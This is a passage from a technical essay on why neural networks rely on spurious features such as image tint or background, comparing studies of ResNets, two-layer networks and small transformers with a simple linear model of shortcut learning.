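The same thing partly happens in neural networks. They also learn a spurious feature early in training, and its contribution to the output can also level off once the gradient from the minority examples is large enough to counter its growth. But in a network, the invariant feature is not guaranteed to eventually dominate, as it is in the linear classifier. The linear classifier receives the animal's shape as a number, whereas a network has to learn to compute it from pixels and may not succeed.

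A network has no single pair of weights to divide, so researchers usually measure its reliance on the spurious feature by its accuracy on examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

### Duplicating the majority

On real images, statistical and geometric skew usually occur together. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues built pairs of datasets that contain the same images and differ only in how often some are repeated. For a two-class task, they made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matches the label and one with the feature reversed. Together the copies form a control dataset in which the feature is unrelated to the label. For the skewed dataset, they repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating a point does not change which classifiers separate the data or by what margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious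 feature must come from the unequal counts.

They tried this on two tasks:

| | Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | fully connected, three layers | ResNet, 20 layers |
| Spurious feature | a second channel, all on or all off | coloured lines in ten configurations, one per class |
| Distinct images | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Control dataset | 60,000 | 50,000 |
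| Skewed dataset | 330,000 | 455,000 |

In the CIFAR-10 control dataset, every image appears once with each of the ten line configurations. The skewed version has 410,000 images with the matching lines and 45,000 with other lines, a ratio of about nine to one rather than the ten to one given in the paper.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran each task with a weak spurious feature (strength 0.1) and a strong one (strength 1). At test time, they changed the feature's strength and also moved all the examples into the majority or the minority group. In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed dataset was less robust to these shifts than the one trained on the control dataset.

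The four-point model predicts this result. At the digits dataset's alignment rate of 10/11, the spurious contribution would level off at 1.15, while in the control dataset it would stay at zero. The skewed dataset also has 5.5 times as many examples, so each pass makes more updates, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since extra training in the linear model lowers the ratio of spurious to invariant weight.

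The ResNet trained on the control dataset was not completely robust either, although that dataset has neither kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how networks learn their internal features.

### When the geometry is to blame

Geometric skew requires that a small group of examples be easier to fit than the whole dataset. A network has no obvious norm to compare, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far the weights move from their starting values before the network fits the training set. This distance grew with the number of images when the learning rate was fixed, but levelled off with Adam and a decaying learning rate. They attribute the levelling off to the decay.

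They then looked for this kind of failure in ResNets. In one experiment, the coloured lines matched the class on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and took one of the other nine configurations on the rest. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points when the correlation changed at test time. The counts are skewed in this dataset too, so geometry may not be the only cause of the drop.

The result on a task with cats and dogs is more surprising, because the obvious spurious feature, the tint of the image, isn't correlated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted almost all of the 18,000 training images blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy dropped by at least 20 points.

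The tint splits each picture unevenly between the blue and green channels. The sum of the channels is the same picture whatever the tint, but their difference is a positive copy of the picture for blue images and a negative copy for green ones. A classifier that uses the difference to detect cats therefore classifies nearly all the training images correctly but gets the green ones wrong. The difference acts as a spurious feature with a tiny minority group, even though cats are no more likely than dogs to be blue. The failure was smaller when a tenth of the training images were green.

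Accuracy fell most, by at least 27 points, when Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made the line brighter at test time. That channel also contains a faint copy of the picture, so the two features do not have separate coordinates, which breaks the fifth condition for an easy-to-learn task. When they erased the picture from that channel and left only the line, accuracy no longer depended on the line's brightness, which is good evidence for their explanation.

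### What changes when features must be learned

In a linear classifier, the speed of a weight does not depend on the weight's own size, except through the margins. In a network with several layers it does. Suppose each of the two inputs passes through two weights in turn, which start out equal, so that the overall weight on an input is the product of the two. Gradient flow then moves each overall weight at its speed in the linear model multiplied by twice its current size. Early in training, with exponential loss on the four points,

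w_inv grows like exp(2t),  w_sp grows like exp(2B(2p − 1)t)

A modest difference in how fast the weights grow now produces a large difference in their sizes. With p = 0.9, B = 2 and both overall weights starting at 0.0001, the invariant weight is only about 0.008 when the spurious weight reaches 0.1, compared with about 0.07 in the linear classifier. With B = 1, the invariant weight grows faster, and the spurious weight is about 0.025 when the invariant weight reaches 0.1.

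In this small network, the invariant weight still grows without bound and the spurious contribution still tends to the half log-odds w*, so their ratio still tends to zero. Unequal speeds alone therefore do not change the limits from the linear case. Unlike most networks, however, this one has the invariant feature as well as the spurious one available from the start.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines its title term, which comes from earlier work. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening feature i lowers the network's response to feature j at the end of training. The main theorem shows that if two features are slightly coupled through the training examples, the stronger one starves the weaker. It applies to a network whose output is linear in its weights, trained with cross-entropy (the logistic loss, for two classes) and weight decay. The features here are directions that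 the network and the training set determine together, so they need not correspond to properties such as shape or background.

In training on the four points without weight decay, the background only delays the growth of the invariant weight by a fixed amount. The theorem describes a permanent effect because it includes weight decay, which makes training end at finite weights.

The evidence from Colored MNIST is harder to interpret. In this version of the dataset, colour matches the recorded label on 80% of the images in one part of the training data, 90% in the other part, and 10% in the test data. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. But by the earlier formula for a noisy invariant feature, a linear classifier given the digit and the colour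 as two numbers would also settle on a colour weight about 1.58 times its digit weight, so starvation isn't needed to explain the failure.

A comparison with spectral decoupling, which penalises squared outputs and raised test accuracy to 68.4%, does suggest starvation. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. When the digit was visible as well, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%. The ordinary network's predictions from colour were so confident that the digit rarely changed them. The settings for these runs were tuned on the test environment, which probably inflated the 67.2% figure.

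Shah and colleagues found a more extreme effect, both in their slab datasets and in images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label. According to the same randomisation test they used for the slabs, the trained networks used only the digit. Neither ensembles of networks nor adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, fixed the problem on their datasets.

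Here the alignment rate is 1, because no image pairs a zero with a truck. In the linear model with p = 1 and B = 1, both weights grow equally and the classifier uses both features. The networks, however, don't use the harder feature at all, which also leaves them with a small margin.

Later papers tried to make this more rigorous. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets where it is easy to say what a feature is, and give a general definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues that once a network can fit every training example with simple features, it loses its other features, including random ones it had at the start. Its experiments on the stacked images gave this some support.

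None of these results covers the case where a minority group contradicts the simple feature and training continues for a long time. We need theories of how a network changes during training to understand that case.

### Early absorption

Networks most resemble the linear model at the start of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on squared loss. The analysis requires both the width of the network and the number of examples to be somewhat larger than the number of inputs. It proves that during the first iterations, when the network behaves almost like a linear model, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to time. The invariant feature's contribution is proportional to its squared size times the share of examples in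 its class. The spurious feature's contribution is proportional to its squared size times the difference between its frequency in that class and its frequency in the other.

For the four-point dataset, with equally many cows and camels, these formulas give a background contribution that is B²(2p − 1) times the shape's. This ratio equals the slope at which the linear classifier's exact path leaves the origin.

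The network therefore soon gives different outputs to a large majority and a small minority. Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs separate the groups for nearly all examples, provided the difference in group sizes outweighs the noise. They also trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on another coloured version of the handwritten digits. Colour almost completely determined its output up to the second pass over the data.

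A second theorem by Yang and colleagues covers a later stage of training, and its result disagrees with the four-point model. The theorem assumes that the minority's share shrinks as the dataset grows. If the spurious feature also has much less noise relative to its size than the invariant one, the network's output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature.

This result needs the noise. Squared loss on the noiseless four points has its minimum at weights (1, 0), with no spurious weight at all. For B = 1 the exact solution is

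w_sp(t) = ½ [exp(−2(1 − p)t) − exp(−2pt)]

At p = 0.9 the spurious weight rises to 0.34 and then decays to zero exponentially fast. So early absorption happens with both squared and exponential loss, but what follows depends on which loss is used.

### Does the spurious contribution level off?

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies tasks where both features are rules that a network must discover. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determines the label through a rule such as parity, the product of the values at those positions. A simpler rule, applied to a separate group, agrees with the label at rate p. In a typical run, the spurious feature is a parity of 4 positions and the invariant feature is a parity of 10. The network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and is trained on fresh examples throughout.

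The network learned the spurious parity early and the invariant one much later. Easier spurious features delayed the invariant one more, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the invariant one caused some delay. The alignment rate made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the learning time rose sharply. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the invariant rule perfectly.

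To explain the delay, Qiu and colleagues suppose that one part of the network has learned the best prediction from the spurious feature alone and the rest has learned nothing. With logistic loss, that prediction has size ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2w*. Each majority example then contributes to the gradient with weight 1 − p and each minority example with weight p. These weights average to 2p(1 − p) over the data, compared with one half at the start, so the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the spurious feature. This factor is 0.36 at p = 0.9 and about 0.04 at p = 0.99. For the linear classifier with exponential loss, the corresponding factor was the square root of this one, 0.6 and 0.2.

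Next they suppose that the network has split into two parts, one computing the spurious feature with strength γ_s and one the invariant feature with strength γ_c. The loss is then

p ln(1 + exp(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + exp(−γ_c + γ_s)),

up to a constant factor. This is the four-point model with logistic loss, where the two strengths play the role of the weights. Qiu and colleagues state that the best γ_s tends to zero as γ_c grows without bound, and that it stays positive in practice because training is finite. The limit is in fact w*, as for the linear classifier with logistic loss. The best spurious strength falls from 2w* towards w* as the network learns the invariant feature, and it never drops below w* however long training lasts. Only its ratio to γ_c goes to zero.

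This fits their observations better than their own limit does. At high alignment rates, they could still decode the spurious feature from the last hidden layer after long training, even with regularisation. At a rate of about 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the invariant one. The idealised model predicts a weak spurious contribution at that rate, since w* is only 0.20, but it does not explain why the network's representation of the feature faded.

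The division into two parts is an assumption, but it has support. Qiu and colleagues found that in trained networks, some hidden units had large weights on the spurious positions and others had large weights on the invariant ones. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved accuracy, mainly by giving less weight to the units that relied on the spurious positions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid such assumptions by analysing ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network with logistic loss and random starting weights. The label depends on whether the first two of d inputs differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither input is informative without the other. The third input is the spurious feature, and it matches the label at rate p. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the spurious one has an extra push, larger by a factor of about √d, and soon dominates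 every hidden unit.

After that, the spurious feature's growth in each step is proportional to

p − 1/(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the average size of the margins, which are positive for the majority and negative for the minority. Growth stops when m = ln(p/(1 − p)), again 2w*. So the levelling off appears in a network that has to learn its features, at the value the linear model gives when only the background is available.

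The main theorem covers the time before this happens. At a point when XOR on its own would already have been learned, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows, provided the minority's share is much smaller than 1/ln d. By the end of the period the theorem covers, m has reached only about ln ln d, and a minority this small puts the balance point at a larger m. The result is therefore closest to the early phase of the linear model with a strong background, when every cow on sand is misclassified, and it does not show what happens in the limit.

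### The invariant feature may not take over

For the case where the minority's share stays fixed as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation, not a theorem. In their simulations of networks with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the spurious feature overshot its balance point and then shrank, and several hidden units learned the XOR signal at around step 500. The network then classified both groups correctly, although the spurious feature survived in other hidden units.

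The calculation follows a single hidden unit whose spurious part starts at the balance point. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) until it overtakes the spurious part. If the signal starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of time for a 10% minority, 59 for a 1% minority and 400 for a 0.1% minority, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. As in the linear model, the time is finite but longer for a rarer minority.

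It is an open question whether a whole network behaves like this one unit, and there are reasons it might not. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a hidden unit devoted to the spurious feature receives no gradient from the invariant feature. They suggest that, because such units take up part of the network, a small network may never learn the invariant feature.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, give an example of a network that gets stuck. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even, which matched the correct answer at rate p. They counted a run as a success if, at any recorded point, the network correctly answered all 2,048 test examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows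 the share of the 30 runs that succeeded, each lasting 15,000 passes over 16,384 examples.

| Transformer | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With one layer and p = 0.9, nearly every run learned the shortcut immediately and kept it until the end of training. With two layers, a stronger spurious correlation made success more likely. This is the opposite of what happens in the linear model, where p = 0.5 is the best case.

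Chou and Hoang propose an explanation very close to the linear mechanism. Once the network has learned the shortcut, majority examples have almost no loss and almost no gradient, an effect they call shortcut saturation. The misclassified minority examples then supply most of the signal, which a network with enough capacity can use to learn the true rule.

They compared the size of the minority's gradient with the majority's at the end of training. In the linear model, when the spurious weight levels off, each minority example pushes exp(2w*) times as hard as a majority example, which is p/(1 − p):

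| p | p/(1 − p) | 1 layer, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.37 | 2.57 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.84 | 16.8 |

The one-layer transformers match the linear prediction closely. If the gradients are averages within each group, as the comparison implies, a ratio of 9 at p = 0.9 means that the minority's total gradient only balances the majority's.

The directions of the two groups' gradients show why the linear classifier escapes this standoff and the one-layer transformer does not. On the four points with B = 1, the gradients are at right angles, but both push the invariant weight in the same direction. In the one-layer transformers at p = 0.9, the cosine between the gradients was −0.98, so the network had almost no way to improve on both groups at once.

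In the two-layer transformers, the standoff often ended. At p = 0.9 with two heads, the average final cosine was 0.10 in successful runs and −0.65 in the others. The minority's gradient was also larger than balance requires, though this varied greatly between runs. Accuracy on the minority fell to nearly zero, then began rising towards 100% anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training. Successful networks also attended less to the largest number, so they partly unlearned the shortcut, which the linear classifier starting from zero never does.

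Resolving the conflict was not enough. At p = 0.5 with two layers and two heads, the gradients also stopped opposing each other in 28 of 30 runs, and none of those runs succeeded. Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test their explanation, so the evidence for it is correlational.

Imbalance helped under fairly specific conditions. For two-layer networks, it also helped when the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest, with 77% success at p = 0.9 and none at p = 0.5. In a version with three possible answers, the first number is useless as a shortcut when it agrees with the correct answer a third of the time. Success was 0% at that rate and about 90% when the first number agreed more or less often. When this version used the largest number as the shortcut, no two-layer network exceeded 27% success, while a one-layer network reached 50%. When the integers ran only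 up to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded even at p = 0.5. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs at p = 0.9 reached the true rule at some point, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

The shortcut may help here for a simpler reason. The largest number is one of the five that the network has to add, so a network that has learned to read whether that number is odd or even has already learned part of the task. Grass in a photo of a cow, by contrast, is not part of the cow. In the parity tasks of Qiu and colleagues, the spurious feature likewise uses none of the positions that determine the label, and there a stronger spurious correlation made the invariant feature slower to learn.
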